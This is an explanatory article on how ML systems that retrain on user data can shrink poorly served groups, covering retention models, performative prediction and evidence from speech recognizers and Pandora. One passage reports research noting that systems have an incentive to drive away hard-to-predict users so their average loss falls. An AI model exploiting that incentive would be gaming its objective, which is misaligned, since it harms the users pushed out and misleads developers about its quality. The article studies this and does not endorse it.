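# Long-term fairness when learning systems shape their own user populations

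## How a system's choices decide who its future users are

Many machine learning systems learn from the people who use them. A video service bases its recommendations on past viewing, and a chatbot company may tune its model on users' reactions to its answers. How well a system serves people affects whether they keep using it and how often, so each version affects the data its developers use to build the next one. Research on long-term fairness studies what this loop does when a system serves some groups worse than others, especially whether a small gap in quality grows as the loop repeats.

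Speech recognition software, which turns spoken words into text, is a simple example of the loop. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) begins with a recognizer that millions of people use and that makes more errors on minority accents, such as those of non-native speakers. People whose speech it often gets wrong may stop using it. It then no longer receives their recordings, and retraining without them may make it even less accurate for the remaining speakers with the same accent.

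### One turn of the loop

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 900 are native English speakers and 100 are not, and each user supplies the same number of recordings. These are two demographic groups, meaning groups of people who share a characteristic such as first language, dialect, age or ethnicity. The service may have no record of which group each user belongs to.

The developers fit a model to the recordings by average-loss training (empirical risk minimization), choosing the available model with the lowest average error over current users. For speech, the usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If that rate is 5% for native speakers and 15% for non-native speakers, the average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. Suppose the developers find a change that lowers the native rate to 4% but raises the non-native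 rate to 23%. The average falls to 5.9%, so average-loss training selects the changed model. This trade-off arises only when one model cannot fit both ways of speaking at once. A more flexible model might fit both, and the smaller group's only disadvantage would then be having supplied fewer examples.

Either way, the result can be a representation disparity, where low average error hides high error for a group that contributes little training data. Speech recognizers show large gaps between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 prominent recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. Each set compared a standard accent with a minority accent on which the systems did badly. The average gap across systems ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against standard southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented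 against mainstream US English). Over those years, the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets.

Picking out the hardest accents overstates the gap for a typical non-native speaker, and other measurements show smaller gaps. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), by Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, all at the voice AI company Hume AI, tested 40 speech recognizers. Across selected systems, error was 2.15 to 8.04 points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers, though the accent test used only 230 clips, about an hour of audio. Most studies find higher error for non-native speakers, but some find the opposite, as *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes.

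Users then decide whether to stay or leave. Retention is the share of a group's users who stay for the next round, and a retention function gives that share for each level of quality. Suppose 95% of the 900 native speakers and 85% of the 100 non-native speakers stay, which leaves 855 and 85. Arrivals, the new users who join in each round, add 45 native and 5 non-native speakers. The next round therefore starts with 900 and 90, and the non-native share of the recordings falls from 10% to 9.1%. When the developers retrain on those recordings, the accent that already had the higher error gets slightly less weight.

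Disparity amplification is the growth of the gap over successive rounds because badly served users leave or supply less data. A single round does not establish it, because new arrivals may keep the smaller group at a tolerable size, or its shrinkage may cause further shrinkage, depending partly on how steeply retention falls as error rises. The accent measurements do not establish it either. OpenAI trained Whisper, one of the systems Metzger and colleagues ran, on 680,000 hours of recordings collected from the internet, not on requests from its own users, so its accent gap is evidence of disparity but not of a loop. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a "cycle of exclusion" in which poor performance discourages use and so limits data, but presents it only as a possibility. Hashimoto and colleagues likewise call amplification a possibility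 in any system that its developers retrain on user data.

### Reinforcement learning, bandits and repeated retraining

The phrase "learning from users" covers methods that differ in how far ahead they look. In reinforcement learning, a system makes a sequence of decisions and adjusts them according to their results. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out the standard terms. At each time *t* the system observes a state *S<sub>t</sub>*, takes an action *A<sub>t</sub>* and receives a reward *R<sub>t</sub>*, a number that the designers want to be high. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in view of what the system has observed. The horizon *H* is the number of decisions over which rewards add up, and the best policy maximizes the expected total

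V<sup>π</sup>(s) = E<sub>π</sub>[R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>H</sub> | S<sub>1</sub> = s].

When there is no natural end point, designers multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a number below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 decisions ahead.

A contextual bandit is the case *H* = 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates it with advertising, where the state describes the web page a person is viewing, the action is the choice of ad, and the reward depends on both. The choice of ad doesn't affect which page or person comes next. In a service with a changing population, that effect is the important one, because today's recommendation may help decide who is there tomorrow. Learning is myopic if it optimizes the current round's result but ignores the effect on future users.

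Repeated retraining involves no sequence of actions and rewards at all. The developers deploy a model, collect the data that arrive while it runs, fit a new model to those data, and start again. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a compact definition, which in slightly simpler notation reads

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the θ that minimizes E<sub>Z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(θ; Z)].

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the model in use during round *t*, D(θ<sub>t</sub>) is the distribution of data that arises while it runs, and ℓ is the loss, a score for how wrong the model is on an example Z. Deployment may change the mix of people in D(θ<sub>t</sub>) to any extent, but the minimization takes that mix as fixed and has no term for the new model's effect on the next mix, so repeated retraining is myopic too. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a version in which tomorrow's data depend on today's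 data as well as on the model. That version is needed for user populations, because a good model this month does not bring back everyone who left last year. Much of the theory of shrinking groups, including that of Hashimoto and colleagues, concerns repeated retraining rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

In practice, engagement prediction and reinforcement learning overlap. Recommenders mostly use logs of past behaviour to predict engagement (measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, reactions or return visits). *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in recommenders as still largely experimental, but some large services use it. *AIGQ* (Xu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a deployed system that suggests searches on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The system is trained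 by reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on predicted clicks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) partly explains the difference between the two accounts, reporting that companies that use reinforcement learning in production confine it to a narrow component and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

In another case, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tuned a Meta chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart symbols that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They built a reward model, which predicts how people will rate an output, and used its predictions as one of the scores in training. They chose these reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active 8 to 14 days later.

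Retention is hard to use as a training signal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes work at the image-sharing service Pinterest, explains that return visits are sparse, come late, and depend only partly on earlier recommendations. Pinterest's engineers therefore reward behaviour within a session that predicts a later return. Developers can thus use reinforcement learning without accounting for long-term effects on the user population. The chatbot's reward, for example, scores one reply at a time and does not count whether the person comes back.

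### Who the users are, what they want, and what they supply

A system can change who its users are, what its existing users want, or how much data each user supplies. Each change alters the data for the next round, and discussions of feedback often don't distinguish between the three.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses statistical terms to distinguish changes in who uses a system from changes in users' interests. A change in the user base is covariate shift, meaning a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones without changing anyone's mind. When interests change, the shift is in P(y|x), how a given person responds to given content, and is called concept shift. Exposure to a false story, for instance,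 can make a reader find it more credible.

The supply of data can change while both the people and their tastes stay the same. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how, when a recommender is less accurate for some group, its members receive less relevant suggestions, engage less and generate less data, which reinforces the model's initial bias. In the invented speech service, suppose each of the 100 non-native speakers supplies 20 recordings a month, or 2,000 in all. If ten of them leave and the others cut back to 15 each, the total drops by about a third, to 90 × 15 = 1,350. A count of accounts would show a drop of only a tenth, and a count of recordings could not distinguish departures from reduced use.

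Data from a group can also become less useful without shrinking in quantity. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four parts of the United States. Participants described switching to another variety of English, or over-pronouncing their words, to make voice software work. Recordings of this adjusted speech would count as data from the group but teach a recognizer little about how its members ordinarily talk. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, analyse a related gap, in which developers see outcomes only for the people a system accepted. A lender, for example, sees repayments only on the loans it made. They show that using only the observed cases can steer retraining in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that it will converge.

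The fairness problem of shrinking groups concerns who the users are and how much each of them contributes. Changes in what people want, such as political polarization under a recommender, belong to a separate debate about influence. They matter here mainly because an analyst can mistake a change in users' tastes for users leaving.

A system's average error can also fall because users leave. If all 100 non-native speakers left the hypothetical service, its average error would fall from 6% to 5% even though the recognizer had not improved. Krueger and colleagues point out that there is an incentive to drive users away whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm, which does not account for its effect on the user base, will not ordinarily learn to exploit that incentive, but it can still drive people away as a by-product.

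### Why the composition of the user base matters

People who give up on a system lose whatever it offered them, and members of their group who stay may get a worse service. The participants in Liang and Wassink's study reported frustration and feelings of inadequacy, and often blamed themselves even though they recognized that nobody had designed the software with them in mind. How much people lose by leaving depends on their alternatives. Someone who moves to a rival recognizer that works loses little, but someone who controls a computer by voice because of a disability may have no alternative, and will then have to put up with the errors and won't be counted among the users who left.

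The service also loses when users leave. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies platforms that match people with one another, treats retention as the basis of revenue and long-term survival. It also warns that sharing exposure fairly improves retention only by luck, because people differ in how much exposure they need to stay. De Pasquale and colleagues are more hopeful and argue that pursuing fairness over time can improve a recommender's overall performance. Even so, a service has a commercial reason to protect a group only roughly in proportion to the revenue it brings, and a group of 100 in 1,000 brings little. Giving such a group more weight than its numbers therefore needs a justification other than commercial interest.

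Hashimoto and colleagues take their fairness criterion from the political philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off group fares under it. Rawls also held that an arrangement that satisfies this principle lasts, because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. He was writing about social institutions, and Hashimoto and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning by treating accuracy as a resource to distribute. The goal is then to minimize the highest error that any group suffers rather than the average error, and stability means that minority users keep using the system.

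Utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by the total welfare it produces, object that the difference principle favours helping the worst-off group even when everyone else loses more in total. Suppose a change would lower the non-native error from 15% to 14% and raise the native error from 5% to 8%. The worst-off group gains, so the difference principle, applied to error rates, favours the change. But 100 people gain one point each while 900 lose three, and a utilitarian would accept that only if a point of error mattered at least 27 times as much to a non-native speaker as to a native one. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and cite the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1975 defended utilitarianism with diminishing returns as the alternative. On that view, an improvement is worth more to someone who is badly served, so the worst-off group gets limited extra weight. Other critics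 they cite object that Rawls's rule is extremely averse to risk, or that it concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups and individuals. Hashimoto and colleagues leave the dispute open.

Average-loss training resembles utilitarianism in adding up results across people, but it counts only current users, while a utilitarian would also count the welfare of people who have left. Rawlsians and utilitarians can therefore both object when a recognizer's average loss falls because the people it served worst have left, at least if leaving made them worse off. They disagree about how much extra error the majority should accept to prevent those departures.

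## How a small difference in quality can shrink a group

In the hypothetical speech service, the number of non-native speakers fell from 100 to 90 in one round. The group's size after that depends on how well the retrained model serves the remaining 90, how strongly they react to errors, and how many newcomers replace those who left. Hashimoto and colleagues combined these factors in a single equation, which later researchers have extended.

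### The retention model

Users belong to *K* groups, numbered *k* = 1, 2, …, *K*. If the service has λ<sub>k,t</sub> users from group *k* in round *t*, the number in the next round is

λ<sub>k,t+1</sub> = λ<sub>k,t</sub> × ν(R<sub>k</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>)) + b<sub>k</sub>.

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the model in use, and R<sub>k</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>) is its risk for group *k*, meaning the average loss on that group's requests. The retention function ν falls as risk rises, and b<sub>k</sub> is the number of arrivals.

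The developers then refit the model. Write α<sub>k,t</sub> for group *k*'s share of all users in round *t*. Average-loss training chooses the θ that minimizes

α<sub>1,t</sub>R<sub>1</sub>(θ) + α<sub>2,t</sub>R<sub>2</sub>(θ) + … + α<sub>K,t</sub>R<sub>K</sub>(θ).

The two equations form a feedback loop because the first makes a group's size depend on its risk and the second makes that risk depend on the group's size.

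To keep the analysis simple, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that every group has the same retention function, that users respond only to how well the current model serves their group, that arrivals do not depend on quality, and that what each group needs from the system never changes. They analyse expected numbers of users, which leaves out random variation in who turns up. They show that much the same results hold for any smooth rule that sets a group's next size from its current size and its risk.

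The speech service fits the first equation, since 100 × 0.85 + 5 = 90. Suppose retraining never made the recognizer worse for non-native speakers, so that 85% of them stayed in every round. The group would still shrink until departures matched arrivals, at 5/0.15, or about 33 people. A group can therefore lose two-thirds of its members without disparity amplification, because it started larger than its retention rate could sustain. Amplification requires the group's error to rise as the group shrinks, and whether that happens depends on the refitting step.

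### Two groups that need different answers

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the full loop with a small learning problem. Every member of one group supplies the number −1, every member of the other supplies +1, and the service must give everybody the same number θ. The numbers could stand for any setting on which two groups disagree, such as how fast a voice assistant should talk. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the user's own number, and the retention function is ν(loss) = e<sup>−loss</sup>, so about 37% of users with a loss of 1 stay, compared with about 2% of users with a loss of 4. Suppose that 1,000 newcomers from each group arrive in every round.

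The average loss is lowest when θ is the average of all the numbers supplied. When the groups are equal in size, θ is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. Each group then has about 1,582 members (1,000/(1 − 1/e)), of whom 582 stayed from the previous round and 1,000 are new. This is a fixed point, because θ and the group sizes stay the same in every round, and it treats the two groups identically.

If the +1 group is instead 1% larger than this and the −1 group 1% smaller, the average moves to θ = 0.01. This lowers the larger group's loss by about 0.02 and raises the smaller group's loss by the same amount. Retention in the larger group rises by about 2% of its former level. With 1% more members and 2% better retention, that group keeps about 3% more people than it would if the groups were equal. But those who stay make up only 1/e of the next round, and the number of newcomers doesn't change,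 so the group ends up 3%/e, or 1.10%, above its equal size. The imbalance has grown by a factor of 3/e ≈ 1.10. It grows by about the same factor in the next round, and so doubles roughly every seven rounds.

The table follows the two equations from a starting lead of 100 people. Group sizes are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share of users | Smaller group's loss | Smaller group's retention |
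|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,630 | 1,530 | 48.4% | 1.06 | 34.5% |
| 7 | 1,690 | 1,490 | 46.9% | 1.13 | 32.3% |
| 14 | 1,810 | 1,410 | 43.8% | 1.26 | 28.3% |
| 21 | 2,110 | 1,300 | 38.0% | 1.54 | 21.5% |
| 28 | 2,890 | 1,170 | 28.8% | 2.03 | 13.2% |
| 35 | 4,750 | 1,080 | 18.6% | 2.65 | 7.1% |

A developer watching the user numbers would see little change for the first 14 rounds. The average loss would look reassuring throughout, because it falls from almost 1 to about 0.6 while the smaller group's loss more than doubles. In this example, the average loss equals 1 − θ².

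The smaller group never disappears. As θ approaches +1, its loss approaches 4, its retention falls to about 2%, and its size levels off near 1,019. Of these, 1,000 are newcomers, nearly all of whom try the service once and leave. A monthly count of active users would show a steady group of about a thousand people, even though almost nobody stays. The larger group grows without limit because this retention function keeps everyone whose loss is zero, so the smaller group's share tends towards zero. Real services also lose some satisfied users, which affects the result.

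### The condition for instability

Whether an equal state survives small disturbances depends on two quantities: how much a change in the mix of users alters each group's loss after retraining, and how much a change in loss alters retention. For groups of equal size with equal risk R, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unstable whenever

ρ > K(1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|.

On the right-hand side, |ν′(R)| is how steeply retention falls as risk rises. 1 − ν(R) is the share of users who leave in an ordinary round, which at a fixed point is also the share who have just arrived. The right-hand side is therefore small, and instability easy to reach, when users react strongly to quality and newcomers make up little of the population.

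The left-hand side, ρ, describes the learning problem. It is the largest eigenvalue (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector that keeps its direction) of the matrix

∇L H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L<sup>⊤</sup>.

∇L lists how fast each group's loss changes as the model's parameters change. H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss. When H is large, a change in the mix of groups moves the model only slightly. So ρ is large when a slight change in the mix moves the model a long way, and that move lowers one group's loss while raising another's.

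In the two-group example, the groups' losses change at rates of −2 and +2 as θ increases from 0. The Hessian is 2, so its inverse is 1/2. (Hashimoto and colleagues give 1/2 as the Hessian, but their result is correct.) The matrix has 2 on its diagonal and −2 elsewhere, so its largest eigenvalue is 4. The right-hand side is 2(1 − 1/e)/(1/e) = 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the equal state is unstable.

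Rearranging the condition gives ν(R) + |ν′(R)|ρ/K > 1. The left side is the factor by which a small imbalance grows in each round. Here it is 1/e + (1/e)(4/2) = 3/e, as before. For groups that differ in size or risk, Hashimoto and colleagues give a longer version based on how each group's next size responds to every group's current size.

The process can begin without anyone favouring either group. In a simulated classification task in the same paper, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and random fluctuations were enough to make them unequal. The equal state is even less stable if users' loss is the plain distance from θ rather than the squared distance. The best θ is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's number as soon as that group has one more member, so the equal state is unstable under any retention function.

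### What slows or stops the loop

The example depends on using a single model for groups that need different things. If the service could tell the groups apart and give each its own number, everyone's loss would be zero whatever the mix. The mix also doesn't matter when one model happens to suit everyone, because each group's loss is then already at its lowest, so every entry of ∇L is zero, and so is ρ. This argument assumes plentiful data from both groups.

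In this example, insensitive users slow the loop but don't stop it. Suppose that retention is e<sup>−c × loss</sup>, where a smaller *c* means that people care less about errors. The growth factor becomes e<sup>−c</sup>(1 + 2c). At *c* = 0.01, only about 1% of users leave each round at the equal state, but an imbalance still grows, doubling in about 71 rounds. Very sensitive users can stabilize the mix. At *c* = 2 the factor is 0.68, because so few people stay that each round consists mostly of newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. However, the service then loses 86% of its users every round.

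In this example, arrivals greatly slow the growth of the imbalance because they don't depend on quality. Without arrivals, the relative imbalance between the groups would triple each round, since nothing would dilute the 3% advantage in the calculation above. Equal arrivals reduce that factor from 3 to 1.10. They could not do so if satisfied users recruited their friends and disappointed users discouraged theirs from joining, because the inflow would then favour the larger group too.

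Departures unrelated to quality also help, by making room for newcomers. If a fifth of users leave each round however well the service treats them, retention is 0.8 × e<sup>−loss</sup>, the growth factor falls to 0.88, and the groups return to equal size. If only a tenth leave for such reasons, the factor is 0.99. A small imbalance then fades very slowly, but a large one, such as 70% to 30%, grows towards a lasting split of about 80% to 20%. Stability in the technical sense covers only small disturbances, so a service that recovers from ordinary fluctuations might not recover from a badly chosen launch market or a faulty update that drives away half of one group.

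These variations suggest that the equal state is a borderline case, since modest changes in behaviour can make it stable or unstable. The example therefore shows that average-loss training can turn equal treatment into very unequal treatment, but not that it usually does. Whether this happens in a real service depends on the slope of its retention function, which cannot be derived from theory.

### Other models of the same loop

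*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses the mathematics of natural selection to study which results hold under different assumptions. In its model, no users arrive from outside, and a group's share of the population grows if the system is more accurate for that group than for others. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if developers always deploy the most accurate classifier available for the current population, every stable outcome contains only one group. A mixed population can be a fixed point, but any small disturbance pushes it away from that point.

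The proof uses the fact that, for any one classifier, average accuracy is a linear function of the mix of groups. The best achievable accuracy at each mix is therefore the upper edge of many straight lines, which is a convex curve with its highest points at the ends. The population moves along this curve toward higher accuracy until only one group remains. The two-number example follows the same pattern, since its average loss of 1 − θ² is highest when the groups are equal and lowest when only one group uses the service.

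Without arrivals, even a flexible model may not protect the smaller group. Saig and Rosenfeld trained an image-recognition network on a standard set of photographs, treating the original pictures as one group and their mirror images as the other. A single network can handle both, but in simulation an even mix was unstable because whichever group was larger was classified slightly more accurately. Selection of this kind can leave even the surviving group worse off, since accuracy was higher with an even mix (93.5%) than with either group alone (92.6%).

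Imperfect learning sometimes keeps a mixed population stable. Practical algorithms minimize a stand-in for the error rate or memorize noisy training data, and Saig and Rosenfeld construct cases in which the resulting biases of two groups cancel out. They found a stable mix of this kind in an experiment with handwritten digits and deliberately wrong labels. They caution that their theorems describe only where a population ends up, not how fast it gets there. An outcome that takes a thousand retraining rounds may never matter to a service that replaces its system every two years. They also caution that real people belong to several overlapping groups.

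*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender whose users have either popular or niche tastes. The recommender guesses each visitor's type. A correct guess makes people of that visitor's type more likely to visit in future, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to. The two types can never both abandon the service, but if the share of popular-taste users exceeds a threshold, the system moves towards losing all its niche users. In one simulated set-up, where the threshold was 35%, niche users stopped coming when half of all users had popular tastes, but both types stayed when only a quarter did. Both types also stay, whatever their shares, if their data differ enough for one classifier to recognize each type reliably.

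The threshold moves as visiting rates change. In another simulation, half of all users had popular tastes and the threshold began at 53%, so both types visited more often at first. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche users gradually left. Early growth in a group's use is therefore weak evidence that the group will not shrink later.

Competition between services changes the results more than any of these refinements. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups that divide their time among several services, each of which retrains on the users it attracts. In every stable outcome that the system returns to after a disturbance, each group uses just one service. With two services in the two-number example, one could settle on −1 and the other on +1, and everyone would have a loss of zero. The feedback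 that harms a group under a single provider then helps it. This requires a provider willing to specialize in the group, and Dean and colleagues assume no more services than groups, so some groups may still have to share.

### Performative prediction

The retention model is one case of a more general problem, in which deploying a model changes the data its developers later see. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of this problem that also covers lenders, traffic forecasts and many other systems. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. The central object is again D(θ), the distribution of data under model θ.

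The theory defines a good model in two ways. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. The loss used in this second comparison, the expected loss of θ on D(θ), is called the performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasizes that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model that is far from an optimal one.

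Perdomo and colleagues also give a general test for whether retraining settles down. It uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data: changing the model by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε, measured by how far probability has to shift and how much of it;
- γ, the least curvature of the loss, which must be above zero;
- β, a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change.

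If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. Convergence can fail if ε is at or above γ/β, or if either condition on the loss does not hold.

The two-number example lies just outside the guarantee. For squared distance, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. If the developers wait for the user numbers to settle before each retraining, then near the equal state, moving θ by one unit moves the average of the data by 2/(e − 1), or about 1.16 units. Each retraining therefore moves θ further from zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation, since 2/(e − 1) and 3/e both exceed 1 because e is less than 3.

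User populations usually don't settle between updates, and the original theory ignores who was there before. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) takes the earlier population into account. Its condition for convergence is stricter, ε < 1/(1 + β/γ), where ε now also limits the influence of the present distribution. When γ equals β, the limit falls from 1 to 1/2, and the paper gives an example in which retraining fails to converge for any ε above that limit. The retention model must also track the number of users as well as the mix, because a thousand newcomers change a small population more than a large one.

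The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this version with memory as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. The state is the current distribution of data, the action is the choice of model to deploy, and the reward comes from the performative risk. Repeated retraining is a myopic strategy in this process, and it never tries out models to learn how people respond.

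Anticipating users' reactions would not by itself protect the smaller group. In the version of the two-number example where a fifth of users leave regardless of quality, retraining is stable with equal groups and an average loss of 1. But if the service kept θ near 0.9 until the numbers settled, the +1 group would make up about 82% of users and the average loss would be only 0.64. A developer who predicted users' reactions perfectly, but cared only about average loss among those who remained, would therefore choose this performatively optimal model, even though it gives the −1 group a loss of about 3.6 and drives most of its members away. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, but their bound on the distance is more than 3 here, which is uninformative because the sensible values of θ span only 2.

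Stability does not imply fairness either. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example much like the one above, with two groups that start at 70% and 30% of users. In each round the larger group gains a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. Its share rises to 74% after one round and reaches 100% after about six. The model then serves that group perfectly and is performatively stable. Researchers have since used the framework to study fairness directly, including Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who compare lending policies by the populations each would create in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*.

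The most general result so far concerns stability alone. Some problems have no stable model, and in others finding one is, as far as anyone knows, computationally intractable. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both obstacles by letting developers choose at random among the models from past rounds. They consider learning methods with "no regret", meaning that over many rounds their average loss comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A random mixture of the models such a method produces is always close to stable, however people respond to it, and the result extends to populations with memory. Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods naturally prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean loops where developers have to keep replacing the model because it no longer fits the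 data. In the two-number example, a model fixed at +1 is stable in this sense, because it fits its data increasingly well as the −1 group's share shrinks.

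## Whether badly served groups really leave

Field experiments on live services give some idea of how steeply retention falls as service gets worse. Other studies show which groups get worse service and what people do about it besides leaving.

### Which groups get worse service

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford found that the leading speech recognizers made twice as many errors on words spoken by African Americans as on the same words spoken by white Americans (Stanford News, *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret …*). The accent tests by Metzger and colleagues suggest that such gaps have lasted. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports from earlier work that recognizers do worst on children and best on adults below old age, though one study found no effect of age. Illness may also raise error rates. *Challenges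 in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites error rates of 15% to 34% for older adults with normal cognition, and 23% to 34% for those with memory complaints, mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

Studies disagree on whether speech recognition systems make more errors for women than for men. According to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, most studies find more errors for women, while *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* cites several that found fewer. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), men had higher error rates than women in every analysis and with every system, but the difference was often not statistically significant. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which tests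 systems that transcribe individual speech sounds, found similar error rates for both sexes in three sets of recordings.

Some measured gaps probably come from the test data. In one widely used set of recordings, recognizers made more errors on people aged 31 to 45 than on any other age group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* treats this as a likely sign of badly balanced speaker groups, since there is no obvious reason for that age range to be the hardest to recognize. The loop requires a gap that disadvantages the same group round after round, and accent and dialect gaps fit that description much better than sex gaps.

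Chatbots also serve some people worse. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, produced 190,911 variants of about 174,000 real requests for help with writing, varying how fluent the English was. They compared the answers of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they mirrored a user's vocabulary and rhetoric, and answers to the least fluent requests were substantially worse overall. Someone who gets a weaker essay than a fluent writer would have got may never find out, and so has less reason to leave than someone who can tell at once that a voice assistant has misheard a command.

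Public test data limit what researchers can measure about recommenders. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divides the 620 test users of a film-rating data set by sex, age and occupation into 12 groups, which range from two to 279 members. In a job-recommendation data set, 523 test users form 36 groups, some with a single member. The theory predicts that the smallest groups will fare worst, but they are the hardest to check because average quality for one or two people is mostly noise.

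### How much worse service drives people away

The most detailed evidence on leaving comes from experiments with advertising, which companies can easily vary at random. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the US internet radio service Pandora ran such an experiment on almost 35 million listeners. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine groups of listeners. Depending on the group, Pandora's mobile app interrupted listeners three, four or six times an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads each time. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout the 21 months, and Pandora assigned new listeners to a group at random when they signed up. Because advertisers did not fill every slot, the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

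Total listening time fell linearly, by about 2.1% for each additional ad per hour, and by the last month the group with the most ads listened about 4.5% less than the group with the fewest. The effect on leaving was small. Goli and colleagues count listeners as having left if they did not listen in the last two months. At the usual load of 3.6 ads an hour, their estimates imply that about 53% had left, and each additional ad per hour raised that share by 0.34 percentage points. Increasing the load from the lightest level to the heaviest, a rise of 84%, therefore raised the share who left by less than one percentage point.

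These numbers suggest, roughly, that such a service is far from the runaway case. Suppose two groups of equal size have Pandora's retention, and the 21 months count as one round. By the instability condition in the previous section, a small imbalance grows only if the smaller group's extra departures outweigh the levelling effect of newcomers. If that group is 1% below its equal size, its service must worsen by the equivalent of 0.01 × 0.53/0.0034, or about 1.6 extra ads an hour, for the imbalance to grow. That is more than 40% of the usual load, and few recommenders are likely to be so sensitive to their mix of users.

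Goli and colleagues also estimated the effects by age. The table's first column of figures combines their estimates at the usual ad load, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Age | Share who had left | Extra leaving per added ad (percentage points) | Extra paid subscriptions per added ad (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 61% | 0.14 ± 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 18–24 | 55% | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.09 |
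| 25–54 | 50% | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 55 and over | 55% | 0.22 ± 0.23 | 0.21 |

The age groups differ far more in how many people leave regardless of ads than in how they react to ads. Teenagers left about 12 percentage points more often than people aged 25 to 54, but the estimates show no clear difference in their sensitivity to ads. Most of the teenagers who left Pandora would have left anyway, so an analyst could easily misread their departures as a sign that it served them badly. Older listeners more often responded to ads by paying for the ad-free version, which kept them in Pandora's data. Differences between men and women were negligible.

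The effect on listening grew for 12 to 15 months before levelling off at about three times its initial size. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening also took over a year to settle in a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. A company that tests each new model for a few weeks would therefore miss most of the model's effect on who stays.

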